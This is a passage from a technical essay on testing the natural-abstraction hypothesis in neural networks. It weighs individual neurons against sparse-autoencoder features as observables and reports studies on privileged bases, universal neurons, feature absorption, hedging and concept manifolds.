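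Mediation is harder to establish. One test swaps the $X_2$ activations of two inputs that have the same value of $\Lambda$. If a classifier can tell the swapped $(X_1, X_2)$ pairs from the original ones on new data, $X_1$ and $X_2$ still depend on each other given $\Lambda$, and mediation fails. If it can't, mediation is still unconfirmed, because a better classifier might succeed. So no such test can verify the "perfect mediation" assumed in the example above. Probes have the reverse limitation for redundancy, which they can confirm but not refute.

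Probes also need labels, so they can only test concepts that the experimenter has already thought of.

### Searching for an unknown latent

The earliest of the search methods, in *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, is a procedure for finding what many variables have in common:

1. Start with a value for every variable and a model of their joint distribution.
2. Pick one variable at random and discard its value.
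3. Draw a new value for it from its distribution given all the others.
4. Repeat many times, and see what information about the starting values survives.

In the long run, only perfectly redundant information survives repeated redraws. Suppose the variables are a coin and a written record of how it landed. If the record is perfect, the result is never lost, because each variable determines the other when it is redrawn. But almost no information about the result remains after 100 redraws if the record is wrong 10% of the time.

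The result therefore depends on when the procedure stops. For a stick measured $n$ times with noise, each round redraws the length and then all the measurements, which moves the length by about $1/\sqrt{n}$ times the error of one measurement. After $T$ rounds the length has drifted by about $\sqrt{T/n}$ times that error, so it is roughly preserved if $T$ is much smaller than $n$ and lost if $T$ is much larger. The essay works with infinitely many variables and leaves open how to take the limits. A network has a finite number of activations, so the experimenter has to choose $T$.

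Lorell and Wentworth later replaced the long sequence of redraws with a single step. For each observable $X_i$, they draw a new value $X'_i$ from the distribution of $X_i$ given all the other observables. The list of new values, $X'$, is the proposed latent. If each observable contains a shared concept plus its own noise, the redraw keeps the concept and replaces the noise. For $X'$, a small error on the strong redundancy condition guarantees a small mediation error, so the experimenter only has to check redundancy.

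They also prove that, for three or more observables, if any latent has errors $\epsilon_{med}$ and $\epsilon_{red}$, the redundancy error of $X'$ is at most $9\epsilon_{med} + 7\epsilon_{red}$. In their test with 24 noisy measurements of one quantity, $X'$ had a redundancy error of 2.13 bits, so the bound rules out any latent over those measurements with both errors below about 0.13 bits.

The proof doesn't cover the case of two observables. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, a 2025 essay, claimed a related result for that case: if a latent is nearly redundant over $X_1$ and $X_2$, redrawing it from $X_2$ alone should increase the error by at most a constant factor. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found counterexamples in which the factor grows without limit. The counterexamples put nearly all the probability on one outcome and tiny probabilities on the others, and everyone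 involved at first mistook such cases for numerical errors. The 2026 proof in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* restores the main result that depended on this step, but Lorell is still looking for a constructive proof, which would show how to build the latent.

Another method turns the search into a single optimisation. Suppose $\Lambda$ is a function of the $n$ observables, and let $S = \sum_i I(X_i; \Lambda)$ be the total information that they individually give about it. Then

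$$\sum_i H(\Lambda \mid X_i) = nH(\Lambda) - S, \qquad \epsilon_{med} = C + H(\Lambda) - S$$

where $C$ is the mediation error of a constant, the total dependence among the observables. For a fixed entropy $H(\Lambda)$, a larger $S$ lowers both the mediation error and the sum of the redundancy errors. The experimenter can therefore choose an entropy, maximise $S$, and then repeat with a different entropy. A good natural latent exists if both errors are small at some entropy.

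All of these methods fail on raw activations for the same reason. If each observable identifies the input, redrawing one given another returns its old value, so $X'$ is a copy of the original data. Every function of the input is then perfectly redundant, so the optimisation gives any two functions with the same entropy the same score. For example, an arbitrary division of the images into two equal groups scores the same as a real concept that divides them equally. Only the bins, the noise or the limits on the decoder can distinguish such functions, so these choices largely determine what the search finds.

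A network can be trained to do this kind of search, at least for related problems. In *Lossy Common Information in a Learnable Gray-Wyner Network*, de Andrade, Harell and Bajić (2026) trained a three-channel compression system for computer vision that separates information shared between tasks from information specific to each. The shared channel plays a role similar to that of a natural latent, although the system was designed for efficient compression.

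### A proposed test on handwritten digits

Lang, Jenner and Chan sketched an experiment that would look for a latent without labels, using the 784 pixels of each MNIST image as observables. The experimenter would first train and freeze a model of the probability of each image. A second network would then compute $\Lambda$ from the image. $\Lambda$ would start as an exact copy of the pixels, so the pixels would be trivially independent given $\Lambda$. Training the second network would shrink the entropy of $\Lambda$ while penalising any dependence that reappeared between each pixel and the rest.

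Ideally, $\Lambda$ would encode the digit, or more realistically the digit and the handwriting style. If all the training images show the same digit, $\Lambda$ should encode only the style. A second experiment would repeatedly resample the pixels, one at a time, and check whether the information that survives matches $\Lambda$.

Lang, Jenner and Chan offer the experiment as a starting point for others and list several difficulties with it. The penalty has 784 terms, and the mutual informations may be too hard to compute or optimise. The learned model of the images will give high probability to some images that don't look like digits. A latent with low entropy might still not be the smallest mediator, meaning one that every other mediator determines. The result could also be hard to interpret even if it contained only digit and style.

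The determinism problem arises here too. If pixel values are continuous, a copy of the image has infinite entropy, and so does any continuous function of it that isn't constant over large regions. The entropy can't guide training until the experimenter adds noise to $\Lambda$ or bins it. Single pixels are also poor observables, since a corner pixel is nearly always blank and carries almost no information about the digit. The experiment could still find a small mediator, but the digit would fail the strong redundancy condition unless the experimenter first merged pixels into large regions of the image.

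### When two models almost agree

The theory assumes that Alice and Bob give exactly the same probabilities to the observables, but two trained networks will agree only approximately. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, published in June 2024, shows that a fairly small disagreement can leave Alice and Bob with completely different natural latents.

Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the input and output of a communication channel, each a million bits long. Alice assigns probability $1 - 2^{-50}$ to the channel copying perfectly and $2^{-50}$ to its being broken, in which case the output is random. Bob assigns the same two probabilities in reverse. $X_1$ is a natural latent for Alice with an error of about a billionth of a bit, and a constant is a natural latent for Bob with about the same error. The two latents differ by a million bits, yet the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agents'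 distributions is only about 50 bits in either direction.

A difference of 50 bits is small for models of long texts. Two language models that differ by 0.005 bits per token on average differ by 50 bits over a document of 10,000 tokens, so similar test scores don't guarantee that two networks have similar natural latents.

Several readers of the essay doubted that this is a defect. Alice and Bob have very different beliefs about the channel, and 50 bits of evidence is enough to change someone's mind completely. One reader argued that networks trained on slightly different data are unlikely to differ this way. That seems right for most pairs of networks, but it means a convergence theorem needs a better measure of closeness than the divergence, and the essay doesn't supply one.

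The resampling construction helps somewhat. Alice's and Bob's resampled latents still differ by about a million bits, but what each value of the latent implies about the observables differs by only about 100 bits on average. A July 2024 addition to the essay proves a general bound of this kind, though the bound weakens as the number of observables grows. Wentworth and Lorell still assumed exact agreement in their 2025 paper, and in the discussion that followed they acknowledged that approximate agreement remained a problem. They pointed to the version of the theory in *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar*, which is based on the shortest programs that reproduce the data. A commenter replied that this version avoids the problem only by giving both agents the same data points.

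The essay on tiny mixtures suggests building the theory around a single true distribution, and experiments can do the same by running two networks on the same inputs. Any natural latent the experimenter finds is then specific to those inputs, and a different mixture of inputs may have a different one. A follow-up from August 2024, *a robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural*, proves that if a latent remains approximately natural as the proportions of a mixture change, it is approximately natural over each component. For a language model, the experimenter could therefore vary the proportions of code, news and fiction in the input and keep only the latents that remain approximately natural in every mixture.

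## Should individual neurons be the observables?

The architecture already supplies the simplest list of observables, with the first neuron of a layer as $X_1$, the second as $X_2$, and so on. Nobody has to train a second network to find the neurons, and two experimenters who study the same network will list the same ones. A fixed list also prevents an experimenter from searching through recodings until one passes the test.

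### Which axes does the architecture make special?

Most of a transformer's neurons sit in its MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks, which alternate with its attention blocks. An MLP block reads a vector $x$ from the residual stream and computes

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{out}\,\sigma(W_{in}x + b_{in}) + b_{out}$$

The matrices $W$ and vectors $b$ are weights, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, such as ReLU, that acts on each coordinate separately. The neurons are the coordinates of $\sigma(W_{in}x + b_{in})$.

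Because $\sigma$ acts on each coordinate separately, its effect depends on the choice of coordinates. ReLU turns $(1, -1)$ into $(1, 0)$. If we first rotate by 45 degrees, the same point becomes $(\sqrt2, 0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives $(1, -1)$. Researchers say such a layer has a privileged basis. The changes of coordinates that commute with $\sigma$ are reordering the neurons and, for ReLU, multiplying a neuron by a positive number. Neither mixes observables, so neither affects mediation or redundancy, and the architecture therefore fixes the neurons precisely enough for the theory.

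No activation function acts on the individual coordinates of the residual stream. Every block reads from the stream and writes to it through weight matrices, so rotating the whole stream and adjusting the matrices to match gives the same outputs. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tried this on a language model with 200 million parameters. They first simplified its normalisation step, the only operation that depended on the basis, without hurting performance. The rotation then changed the test loss much less than changing the random seed does. Therefore, if each residual coordinate is an observable, two networks with identical outputs can have different natural latents.

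Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, show how much the choice of units matters. They looked for the smallest set of units that could preserve subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B while every other unit was held at its average value. The set was about 100 times smaller when the units were MLP neurons than when they were coordinates of the MLP's output, after multiplication by $W_{out}$. With a better method of ranking units, about 200 neurons were enough, roughly the number needed with SAE features.

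### Training makes some residual axes special anyway

In a typical layer of the model that Elhage and colleagues studied, 20 to 60 of the 1280 residual coordinates reached extreme values. That shouldn't happen if all directions are equivalent, because a large feature would then spread across many coordinates. The coordinates of an activation would look like draws from a Gaussian, which has a kurtosis (a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are) of 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, and randomly rotating the activations lowered it to almost exactly 3.

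Adam, a common training algorithm that scales the update to each weight separately, is a suspected cause of extreme activations in transformers. Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested this by training the same small model twice. The kurtosis of the activations ended more than 100 above the Gaussian value with Adam, but stayed close to it with stochastic gradient descent, which treats all directions alike. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) describes a version of Adam that scales updates in a rotated basis, which nearly eliminates the extreme values.

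A trained network may still depend on these coordinates. *BERT Busters* (2021) reports that disabling a handful of them badly disrupts BERT, an older language model. But a network trained differently would never have had them. This is a problem for a test of natural abstraction, which is supposed to find structure that comes from the world the network models, because these coordinates depend on the training algorithm, which is not part of that world.

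Apart from their extreme values, the axes carry some meaning that recurs between models, but not much. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) ran 627 sentences through 12 language models. They matched each residual coordinate of one model to the most correlated coordinate of another, then measured the correlation on new sentences. It averaged 0.27, which accounts for only about 7% of the variance, and fell to 0.25 after a random rotation. The drop appeared in all 12 pairs of models, and in a separate comparison of networks with different seeds it grew over the course of training. The best rotation they found did far better than the original axes.

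### One neuron rarely determines a concept

MLP neurons avoid that problem, but redundancy is harder to test with them. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a different but overlapping combination of neurons. A single neuron's activation is then ambiguous evidence about any one feature.

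Suppose a neuron fires whenever at least one of several independent concepts is present, and each concept is present in 5% of inputs. If the neuron responds to two concepts, knowing whether it fired leaves about 34% of the original uncertainty about either of them. If it responds to five, about 60% of the uncertainty about each concept remains.

Some neurons are much more selective. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026), one neuron in the language model Pythia-6.9B identifies JavaScript functions among code in several languages with an F1 score of 0.98. (F1 combines the share of JavaScript functions that are identified with the share of identifications that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) Another neuron that also activates on JavaScript scores only 0.09, barely better than the 0.06 from picking at random.

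Clean neurons don't help with the strong redundancy condition, though, because it requires every observable to determine $\Lambda$. A neuron that perfectly detects JavaScript, for example, reveals little about whether a text is about medicine. If each neuron in a layer tracked a different independent concept, the neurons would share no information and the only natural latent would be a constant. The test would then find no concepts in the layer, even though every neuron tracked one. For a concept to pass, every neuron in the layer would have to encode it, and a network that did this would waste nearly all of its capacity.

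An experimenter could use only two neurons that both track JavaScript, but that would mean choosing the observables by the concept under test. The weak condition, which requires only that $\Lambda$ be determined by all the other neurons together when one is left out, is too easy to satisfy. Removing one neuron from a layer of thousands loses very little information, so almost any $\Lambda$ that the full layer determines would pass.

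### Large groups determine nearly everything

One compromise is to group neurons, as with the rolls of the die. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) measured how large the groups would have to be in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*. They picked random neurons from the last layer before the output in image classifiers trained on ImageNet, then trained linear probes on those neurons for new tasks. For ResNet50, probes on a random 20% of the neurons came within 5% of the full layer's accuracy on CIFAR10, which has ten kinds of object.

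The share of neurons needed to keep 90% of the full layer's accuracy varied a lot:

| Network | Neurons in layer | CIFAR10 (10 classes) | CIFAR100 (100) | Flowers (102) | Pets (37) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 | 384 | 30% | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 20% | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| ResNet50 | 2048 | 10% | 50% | 80% | 10% |
| VGG16 | 4096 | 5% | 20% | 20% | 5% |

Two groups of neurons that don't overlap can't both contain more than half the layer. By this standard, an experimenter could divide ResNet50's layer into about ten random groups that each reveal the breed of a pet, but not into even two that each reveal the species of a flower. The standard is lenient, because a probe that is right 85% of the time on ten equally common classes may leave up to 1.1 of the 3.3 bits of information about the class undetermined, by Fano's inequality.

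The redundancy seems to come mainly from width. When Nanda and colleagues retrained ResNet50 with only eight neurons in that layer, it needed about 90% of them. They also found that randomly chosen neurons did better than the same number of random projections of the layer, another sign that neuron axes carry something arbitrary directions don't.

The answer can depend on group size, as an artificial example shows. Suppose a layer's input is 50 independent fair bits, and each of its 1000 neurons outputs the parity of its own random subset of them. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two separate groups of neurons drawn at random.

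- With 20 neurons in each group, the groups are almost certainly independent, so the only natural latent is a constant.
- With 30 in each, each group holds 30 bits of information. Together they can't hold more than 50, so they share 10. Those 10 bits are an exact natural latent, but each is a parity of many input bits, and another pair of groups would share a different 10.
- With 60 or more in each, both groups almost certainly determine all 50 bits, and the natural latent is the entire input.

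No group size singles out any one of the 50 bits. The network in this example has random connections and has learned nothing, so all of these natural latents are trivial.

Similar counting applies to real neurons, which compute weighted sums rather than parities. Each MLP layer of GPT-2 medium has 4096 neurons, which read from a residual stream with 1024 coordinates. Before the nonlinearity, any 1024 neurons with linearly independent weights determine the layer's input at that token position, and therefore the other 3072 neurons. So if we divide the layer into random halves, every function of its input is perfectly redundant between them, even before training.

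Noise or binning reduces this effect, because features that the layer represents strongly can still be recovered from small groups of neurons, while weakly represented ones need large groups. The experimenter must then choose the group size and the noise level, which together determine which concepts pass. Running the same test on an untrained copy of the network would at least show how much of the redundancy comes from width alone.

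### Before or after the nonlinearity

The experimenter must also decide whether to read a neuron's value before or after applying $\sigma$. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) studies how consistently a network represents a concept in different contexts. For example, with images of red and blue squares and circles, subtracting the average activation for red circles from the average for red squares gives a direction for shape, and the blue images give another. The paper's "abstraction score" is the cosine similarity of the two directions, which is 1 if they point the same way.

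Under simplifying assumptions, including an infinitely wide layer, the score after the nonlinearity provably equals the score before it times a factor between 0 and 1. The proof covers ReLU, leaky ReLU, and the error function, a smooth S-shaped curve. So the nonlinearity, which makes neuron axes special, also tends to make concepts less consistent as directions.

They tested the idea on trained transformers by removing the nonlinearity from one MLP block and measuring the residual stream just after it. In the vision model DINOv3, the score for shape rose or held steady in every layer. In the language model Gemma 4 E2B, the score rose for all 18 bilingual concepts they tried, such as the difference between an English word and its Spanish translation. Linear probes generalized to new cases at least as well as before for 17 of the 18, though the average gain in accuracy was only about one percentage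 point.

Only some of this affects the two conditions. The error function is invertible, so applying it to each neuron leaves both exact errors unchanged, even while the abstraction score falls. It does change how well a linear probe can find the concept. ReLU, however, destroys information. If a neuron's value is $-1$ when a concept is present and $-2$ when it is absent, both become zero, and the redundancy error rises. An experimenter who estimates redundancy with linear probes will therefore usually get a better result before the nonlinearity. But the counting argument is also strongest there, so more of the redundancy is due to the architecture alone.

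### Do the same neurons appear in other networks?

If neurons are to be observables that two networks share, the second network has to contain something recognisable as the first network's neurons.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for neurons that recur across five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds. For each neuron in one model, they found the most correlated neuron in each of the others over 100 million tokens. They then subtracted the best correlation they found after randomly rotating the other model's layers, and called a neuron universal if the difference, averaged across the other models, was above 0.5. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons passed (about 1.3%), compared with 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M. The universal neurons usually had clear meanings, such as responding to medical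 text or to a comma in the previous token.

The number of neurons that count as universal depends heavily on the threshold, which is arbitrary. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the analysis on five GPT-2 small models with 5 million tokens. Late in training, 11.33% of neurons were universal at a threshold of 0.4, 5.71% at 0.5 and 2.41% at 0.6. Switching off the universal neurons changed the models' predictions much more than switching off the others, so the few neurons that recur seem to be important.

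The share of neurons that recur across models shrinks as models get larger. Dravid and colleagues compared language models from different families, with up to about 30 billion parameters, and counted pairs of neurons that were each other's best match. The number of pairs grew roughly as the number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At a power of 0.6, a model with 50 times as many neurons has about ten times as many recurring ones, so their share is about a fifth as large. Untrained networks had very few matches, and the number didn't grow steadily with size.

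Dravid and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of superposition. Features compete for a limited number $N$ of neurons, and the feature ranked $r$ has importance proportional to $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta > 1$. The network chooses how cleanly to isolate each feature in a single neuron, a quantity $s_r$, so as to maximise

$$\sum_r r^{-\beta}\log(1 + s_r) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N$$

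where $\kappa$ is a constant. The logarithm means that making a clean neuron even cleaner helps less and less. The best allocation isolates features down to a rank proportional to $N^{1/\beta}$ and leaves the rest mixed across many neurons. Powers of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to $\beta$ between about 1.4 and 2. The model also predicts that recurring neurons become more selective as networks grow while the others stay mixed, and the measurements agree. A feature that is mixed in one network may still be present in another, but in a different mixture, so matching neurons would miss it.

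Most neurons in one network have no counterpart in a second network, so a natural latent over them describes only a single training run. If an experimenter kept only the neurons that recur across networks, the observables would be chosen because the networks already share them. Finding that the networks also share a natural latent over those neurons would therefore be weak evidence of convergence.

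## Should learned features be the observables?

If a network spreads each concept over many neurons, we can look for combinations of neurons that each represent one concept. *A is for Absorption* (2024) summarises the linear representation hypothesis, which is that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. A sparse autoencoder is meant to find those directions. If it succeeds, each entry in its dictionary tracks one concept, and the entries seem much better observables than the neurons.

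### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes an activation vector $a$ from one place in a network, turns it into a much longer list of numbers $f$, and tries to rebuild $a$ from that list. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, write the two steps as

$$f = \sigma(W_{enc}(a - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat a = W_{dec} f + b_{dec}$$

Each column of the decoder matrix $W_{dec}$ is one direction in the dictionary, and $f_i$ is the strength of direction $i$ on this input. The function $\sigma$ is usually ReLU or a variant of it, so strengths are never negative. In the standard version, training minimises

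$$\|a - \hat a\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, called the L1 penalty, pushes most strengths to zero. Many newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest strengths on each input, a design called TopK. A typical TopK SAE might have 16,384 entries, with 64 active on each input.

An ideal dictionary entry's activation is enough to tell whether its concept is present, whereas a polysemantic neuron's activation could reflect any of several concepts. The dictionary can also have many times more entries than the layer has neurons.

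### A feature is already a candidate latent

An ideal dictionary entry summarises what many neurons have in common, as $\Lambda$ does in the theory. Using such entries as observables can hide the latent that the test is meant to find. In the three-bit version of the art project, $B$ was an exact natural latent over $(B, N_1)$ and $(B, N_2)$. If those pairs are two groups of neurons, a perfect dictionary has one entry for each bit. The three entries are independent, so the only natural latent over them is a constant, and the test misses $B$ because the dictionary has already isolated it in a single entry.

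The training objective pushes SAEs towards this outcome by discouraging duplicate entries for a concept. In a TopK SAE, a second entry for $B$ uses up one of the $k$ places. With the L1 penalty, suppose two entries with unit directions $d_1$ and $d_2$ together represent a vector $v = f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2$. By the triangle inequality, $f_1 + f_2 \ge \|v\|$, so the pair has a larger penalty than a single entry pointing along $v$, unless both directions point along $v$. Even then, the duplicate takes up an entry that could have reduced the error elsewhere.

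The pressure for sparsity also removes dependence between related concepts. Suppose 10% of inputs mention an American city, and a fifth of those mention New York. Two entries that tracked these mentions accurately would share 0.069 bits of information, because every mention of New York is also a mention of an American city. But the SAE can use one fewer active entry by adding the "American city" direction to the New York entry and switching the general entry off whenever New York appears. This change, called absorption, lowers the shared information to about 0.002 bits.

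As with the rotated Gaussian pair, this brings a constant closer to mediating and reduces how much information a redundant latent can hold. A test over a good dictionary will therefore tend to give a negative result.

Because learned features are rarely active, a redundant latent over them can hold little information. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the most reproducible features in GPT-2 were active at 0.44% of token positions on average. Knowing whether such a feature is on or off provides only about 0.04 bits, and a redundant latent could hold no more than that plus the redundancy error. The feature's exact strength adds little information because it is zero at 99.56% of positions.

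The weak redundancy condition, which requires only that the latent can still be determined when any one observable is missing, has the opposite problem of being too easy to satisfy. If exactly $k$ entries are active on every input, you can tell whether any one entry is active by counting the active entries among the others. The complete on-off pattern is therefore an exact natural latent over the on-off states, even for an SAE trained on a network that has learned nothing.

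Grouping makes neurons usable as observables, but it doesn't do the same for learned features. A random half of a layer's neurons tends to determine nearly everything the layer represents. A concept with a single dictionary entry, however, falls into one half of the dictionary, and ideally the other half contains no trace of it. Real dictionaries fall short of this ideal, and concepts are also correlated in the world. Entries for "patient" and "dosage" are both active more often in medical writing, so two large groups of entries might share information about a document's topic. Comparing groups could therefore be a sensible test for broad themes, but it would miss most concepts that have clean entries of their own.

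### Two dictionaries for the same network

Neurons are part of the network, but a dictionary of learned features comes from a second training run with its own random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the SAEs' starting weights. They then matched features between the two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They did this once with the encoder vectors, which detect each feature, and once with the decoder vectors, which rebuild the activation from the features. A feature counted as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

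Only 30% of the features passed for a TopK SAE with 131,000 entries on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% for an SAE with 32,768 entries on the much smaller Pythia-160M. About 35% of the features in any one of nine SAEs on Pythia still had no partner in the other eight.

An earlier post from EleutherAI, where Paulo and Belrose work, reported 53% for what appears to be the same Pythia set-up. In that post, adding a third SAE reduced the share of features with no partner from 47% to 35%. The gap between 42% and 53% is a reason not to rely on the exact numbers, but with either figure, two experimenters could study the same network and list substantially different observables.

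The overlap depends on how the experimenter builds the SAE. Paulo and Belrose found that it was lower with larger dictionaries and more active entries, and higher with longer training or an L1 penalty. Gerasimov and colleagues measured overlap across 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, using a looser rule that compared only decoder vectors and let several features share a partner. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of features reappeared in nearly every run and 10% in almost none. With more training, the share that reappeared in almost none levelled off at around 8% after 10 billion tokens.

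With an L1 penalty and similar sparsity, only 0.3% of features almost never reappeared, but the SAE explained 83% of the variance in the activations instead of 89%. An experimenter can therefore get more stable observables by using a dictionary that explains less of the variance.

Features that don't recur may still be real, since many of them make sense. Paulo and Belrose had a language model explain each feature and then use the explanation to guess which passages would activate it. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. The guesses for this feature were right 86.5% of the time, yet its assigned partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. If such features are real, each run finds a different sample of the real features, and any one dictionary is incomplete.

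An interpretable feature isn't necessarily something the network learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the features could still get high interpretability scores, but a far smaller proportion recurred across seeds than with the trained network. Recurrence is therefore the better check of whether the network learned a feature.

It also offers a partial repair. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from those most likely to reappear. After a short period of further training, it reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary SAE. Unlike keeping only the neurons that recur across networks, this doesn't select observables because two networks share them, since every SAE in the pool reads the same network. (Whether separately trained networks have matching features is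 another matter.)

### Width is not a neutral setting

The experimenter also has to choose the SAE's width, the number of entries in its dictionary. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask compared SAEs on GPT-2 with widths from 768 to 98,304. About 65% of the features in a larger SAE resembled a feature in a smaller one, and the rest were new. Many of the similar features came from feature splitting, in which one broad feature becomes several narrower ones. For example, the smallest SAE had a single feature for weekdays, while one with 49,152 entries had features for individual days.

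So "weekday" is one observable at one width and several observables at another. Neither list is wrong, but they can have different natural latents.

A wider dictionary also makes absorption worse, because it has more entries for special cases. An entry for words starting with L may stop responding to "lion" once "lion" has its own entry. Someone testing whether the general entry determines the first letter would then find unexplained exceptions.

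A narrower dictionary has a different fault, which Chanin and colleagues call hedging. If an SAE has too few entries to give a concept its own, it can still reduce its error by mixing some of that concept into the entries for correlated concepts. They show this by training an SAE with one entry on data with two perpendicular features, $f_1$ and $f_2$. $f_1$ is present 25% of the time, and $f_2$ is present in a fifth of those cases and never without $f_1$. The entry should track $f_1$ alone, but training also gave it a component of $f_2$ about a quarter as large as its component of $f_1$.

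We can check that figure by hand. If the encoder and decoder both use one direction at an angle $\theta$ from $f_1$ towards $f_2$, the reconstruction error is lowest where

$$0.20\cos^2\theta + 0.05(\cos\theta + \sin\theta)^2$$

is largest. That happens when $\tan 2\theta = 0.5$, which gives $\tan\theta \approx 0.24$. The L1 penalty doesn't prevent the mixing in this case, because the entry is active no more often than before.

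To look for hedging in real models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 entries to trained SAEs and continued training. If the old entries had contained parts of the missing concepts, they should change along the directions of the new entries. In Gemma 2 2B, the old entries changed this way more than chance would explain at every SAE width from 128 to 65,536, although the effect was much smaller in wide SAEs.

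Hedging leaves traces of one concept in several dictionary entries, which tends to add shared information, while absorption removes shared information. Changing the dictionary's width can therefore change the measured mediation and redundancy errors even though the network stays the same. No known width avoids both hedging and absorption. Matryoshka SAEs, which require the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct activations on its own, reduce absorption but increase hedging.

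### Do features locate the variables a network uses?

These faults might be tolerable if features isolated concepts much better than neurons do. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, introduced in *MIB* (2025), tests this with variables that researchers expect a network to compute. In two-digit addition, for example, one variable records whether to carry a one. The experimenter runs the network on "17+25=" and replaces the chosen features with their values from "30+47=", where there is nothing to carry. If those features hold the carry variable and nothing else, the answer should change from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of swaps that have the predicted effect.

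A learned mask selects which neurons or SAE features to swap. A method called distributed alignment search instead uses the labelled variable to learn new directions. The table below gives scores for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers. The last two rows come from a later competition on the same benchmark, which Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*.

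| Units swapped | City's continent | City's country | City's language | Position of correct answer | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation vector | 53 | 47 | 47 | 46 | 35 |
| SAE features | 64 | 50 | 55 | 58 | 38 |
| Neurons | 68 | 53 | 58 | 66 | 47 |
| Supervised directions | 75 | 58 | 63 | 77 | 54 |
| Supervised, with a tanh function | 84 | 70 | 72 | – | 53 |
| Supervised, with a small network | 83 | 70 | 72 | 81 | – |

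SAE features did worse than neurons in every column. This is a poor result for features, because the "neurons" are mostly coordinates of the residual stream, which the architecture doesn't treat as special. Other dictionaries might do better, since the benchmark used publicly available SAEs and a particular way of selecting features. But MLP neurons also did about as well as SAE features in Arora and colleagues' circuits, so neither result shows a clear advantage for features that could offset their dependence on seed and width.

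The supervised directions are the most accurate, but they can't serve as observables in a test of natural abstraction because the experimenter has to name the concept before the method can find its direction. Arad and colleagues add that very flexible methods may "find" variables that aren't in the network, so the highest scores need further checks.

### Concepts with more than one dimension

Features may also be unstable because many concepts aren't single directions. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences that differed only in one detail, such as the day, year, temperature or colour mentioned. The activations lay along smooth curves and surfaces, with similar values close together. These shapes also affected the output. Moving an activation gradually from the Wednesday average to the Thursday average gradually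 changed the model's predictions.

An SAE can represent such a shape compactly, with a few entries that act together as coordinates, or shatter it, giving each region its own entry. Dilution falls between these, with many entries covering overlapping regions. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on the model and mostly found dilution. Among the features for calendar years, some responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, while others responded to the decade.

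Training runs with different seeds can cut the same curve into different pieces that work equally well. This would explain why features fail to recur even if the network represents the concept in one definite way.

Shattering also produces trivial natural latents. Suppose each text mentions exactly one day of the week, all seven are equally likely, and the dictionary has one on-off feature per day. A single feature leaves, on average, about 2.2 of the 2.8 bits of uncertainty about the day. If the experimenter makes the Monday to Wednesday features one observable and the Thursday to Sunday features the other, either observable is enough to determine which group contains the day. Once that is known, the other group's features are all off, so the two observables are independent. The exact natural latent is therefore whether the day falls in Monday to Wednesday or Thursday to Sunday, a distinction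 that comes only from how the experimenter grouped the features.

It would be better to keep all the directions for days together. Bhalla and colleagues tried to recover such groups by looking for features that are active together more or less often than their individual frequencies would predict. This recovered known groups for temperature and colour, and found a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. Similarity between decoder directions didn't separate the groups well. Bhalla and colleagues regard their co-activation method as a workaround, because features that respond to several things make the groups less distinct.

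Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, build the groups into the dictionary. Their block-sparse featurizers represent an activation $x$ as

$$x = \sum_{g \in S} z_g D_g + \varepsilon$$

where $S$ is a small set of active blocks, $D_g$ is a set of directions spanning block $g$, $z_g$ is a position within the block, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Two of the three versions keep the $k$ blocks with the largest $\|z_g\|$. There is no penalty on individual coordinates, so a block can use all its directions at once. In an example from *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026), a whole circle of colours can switch on as one unit.

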